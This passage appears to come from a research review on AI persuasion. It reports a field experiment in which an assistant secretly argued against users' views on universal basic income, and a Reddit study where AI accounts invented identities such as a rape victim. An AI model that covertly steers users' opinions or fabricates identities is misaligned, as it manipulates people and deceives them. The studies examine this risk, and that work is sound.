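Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, examined whether an experiment could detect such a build-up from partisan news. They found that the effect of one short article or video can last up to a week, but concluded that detecting an accumulated effect would take an unrealistic number of participants. A test is more feasible with AI conversations because their effects are larger. If one conversation has an effect of 0.36 standard deviations and repeated conversations add 0.18, about 485 people per group would be enough to detect the added effect.

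### An assistant with a hidden opinion

For their main experiment, Velez and colleagues built a chatbot service with the usual features, such as web search, file uploads and voice conversations. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants could bring over their preferences from the AI assistant they already used. After four weeks, the team randomly assigned the 3,160 people who were still active to three groups:

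- *Covert persuasion* (1,422 people): for eight weeks, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone without conditions.
- *Overt persuasion* (632 people): the assistant had no such instructions, but at the end of the eight weeks participants had one openly persuasive chat about UBI as part of a survey.
- *Control* (1,106 people): the assistant had no such instructions, and the final chat was about autumn.

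People in the covert group also had the chat about autumn. The researchers paid everyone $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

The covert assistant was supposed to mention UBI only when the conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or poverty. It could argue for UBI at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences.

| | Covert, eight weeks | Overt, one chat |
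|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval | 0.000 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It was significant by the team's preregistered one-sided test, but the corresponding effect on support for $1,500 a month was not. All the groups came from the same participant pool, so a difference in audience can't explain the tenfold gap between the two effects.

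People in the covert-instruction group were also slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant seemed biased or was trying to persuade them. They were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they did not use it measurably less during the experiment.

### Does missed exposure explain the small effect?

The covert assistant mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks a third of the covert group had encountered it. The team then added an economics story to every participant's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered UBI at least once.

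The figure of 0.034 is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes the 40% of the covert group whom the persuasion never reached. If the instructions had no effect on those people, the average effect on the rest was

$$\frac{0.034}{0.60} \approx 0.057$$

This calculation assumes that the instructions could influence people only through conversations that mentioned UBI. It would be wrong if, for example, the instructions also changed how the assistant discussed poverty in general. Velez and colleagues made a stricter, preregistered version that counted only people to whom the assistant had argued its assigned side. The share of such people was 51 percentage points higher in the covert group than in the other two, and the estimated effect per person reached was 0.068, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136.

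Both estimates are far below 0.36. If missed exposure were the whole explanation, the people reached would have moved as much as those who had the overt chat, and the covert group's average would have been

$$0.60 \times 0.36 \approx 0.22$$

The actual average was less than a sixth of that. Missed exposure explains a factor of about 1.7 in the tenfold gap, leaving a factor of about 6 to explain.

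The covert arguments were brief, which is probably important. In a typical covert conversation about universal basic income (UBI), the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Arguments against UBI often began by acknowledging its benefits. Software also removed closing paragraphs that brought up the topic in a forced way.

Secrecy doesn't seem to prevent persuasion. The chatbot in the social media pilot also hid its aim, yet it had an effect of 0.17 standard deviations when the researchers paid people to discuss the topic. Velez and colleagues present this as a check that their type of prompt can work. But the pilot prompt was much less restrained, since it told the model to make the case for social media and not to volunteer any harms. This suggests that the UBI prompt was weak partly because it allowed so little argument.

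Some of the effect of the covert mentions may also have faded before the final survey, since they could be weeks old by then, while the effect of the overt chat was measured minutes later. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect was 0.14 per person reached. This is only weak evidence of fading, because these people may differ from the rest and only about 11% of such openings led to a mention.

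Velez and colleagues also found that people with more persuasive conversations were no more persuaded. They divided participants into thirds according to how many openings their earlier conversations had offered. In the covert group, the top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third had 0.78. However, the experiment was too small to test this properly. The average for the whole group was 1.21, so if the effect grew in proportion to the number of conversations, the top third should have moved further than the bottom third by

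$$0.034 \times \frac{1.87 - 0.78}{1.21} \approx 0.03$$

The standard error of such a difference is about 0.044, so the experiment could easily have missed it.

The experiment covered only one issue, universal basic income. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits into many everyday conversations. They expect covert persuasion to work less well on more divisive issues. A company that wanted to move its users to the left or right could slant answers on many subjects at once, which would give it more opportunities to persuade them but also more chances of being discovered.

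The overt chat may have been less effective than in a typical online experiment. When the team tested the service's two models on paid survey participants before the launch, one conversation about UBI had an effect of 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.36 among the registered voters. The voters had already answered questions about UBI many times and may have wanted to stay consistent. They may also have been harder to persuade in general.

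### Do experiments overstate the danger?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. Few users start one themselves. The team cites Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 were about elections or voting. People who raise politics are probably more politically engaged than average, and such people tend to be harder to persuade.

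Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that persuasiveness is the "easy" part and getting people's attention is the real difficulty. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Writing the messages costs almost nothing, but the campaign still has to pay to reach people.

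*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no sign that campaigns' use of AI changed the outcome of the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that, yet Democrats outperformed the polls by about four points in key races. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% replied and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

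The election results are weak evidence, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. An advertisement is also not a conversation. The reply rates are more informative. Suppose that everyone who stayed engaged responded like the participants in the overt chat, whose support for the UBI payment shifted by 21 percentage points, and that nobody else was affected. For every 10,000 voters the campaign texted, 17 to 34 would stay engaged, and

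$$17 \times 0.21 \approx 4 \qquad 34 \times 0.21 \approx 7$$

of them would change their minds. A model can therefore be very persuasive in conversation and still make almost no difference to a campaign.

This calculation also supports the opposing view that the experiments measure capability correctly and that exposure is a separate quantity. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin (2025) argues that mass influence depends on both how many people see a message and how much it persuades each of them. A low total effect may then reflect a low reply rate rather than a weak persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues also distinguish persuasive capability from reach, and acknowledge that a 14-minute conversation is hard to reproduce when participants aren't paid.

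Exposure can also change quickly. In the field experiment, a news story and some suggested topics nearly doubled the share of people reached in about three weeks. The company that runs a chatbot controls features like these. A small share of conversations can also involve a larger share of people. If 0.5% of all conversations are about elections and these are spread evenly among users, someone who has 50 conversations a month has about a 22% chance of having at least one about elections. Such conversations probably cluster among people interested in politics, so the true share of people who have one is likely to be lower.

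Some settings guarantee exposure to the AI. An employee whose job is to question an AI system about its safety can't ignore its answers, and someone who asks a chatbot for financial advice has already started the conversation. For these people, the effect of a full conversation is more relevant than an average that includes people who never had one.

Experiments may even understate what models can do, because ethics rules limit researchers' methods. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes a study in which researchers from Zurich secretly posted AI-written arguments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts did better than about 98% of the forum's users, partly by inventing identities such as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. In OpenAI's tests, where contractors rated the quality of arguments in the style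 of that forum, the same model reached only about the 78th percentile. The two tests used different measures and different human comparisons, so the gap doesn't show how much the lies helped. Linch still gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world, and estimates that AI's broad persuasive ability is between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because a 10-point effect in an experiment can correctly measure what happens in a long conversation on one topic and still be a poor forecast of what a chatbot will do to a population. In the field experiment, covert persuasion was much weaker even among the people it reached, because staying unnoticed limited what the assistant could write. Total influence is therefore not simply the 10-point effect multiplied by the share of people reached. Experiments have to measure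 capability separately for brief, hidden arguments and for full conversations.

Multiplying average reach by average effect can also go wrong when the people who are easiest to reach are the hardest to persuade. Suppose that half of the population is politically engaged. A chatbot reaches 80% of them and moves those it reaches by 2 points. It reaches 20% of the others and moves them by 10. The averages are a reach of 50% and an effect of 6 points, which suggests a total of 3 points. The correct total is

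$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 10 = 1.8$$

A trial that pays everyone to talk can measure the 2 and the 10, but only a study of ordinary use can measure the 80% and the 20%.
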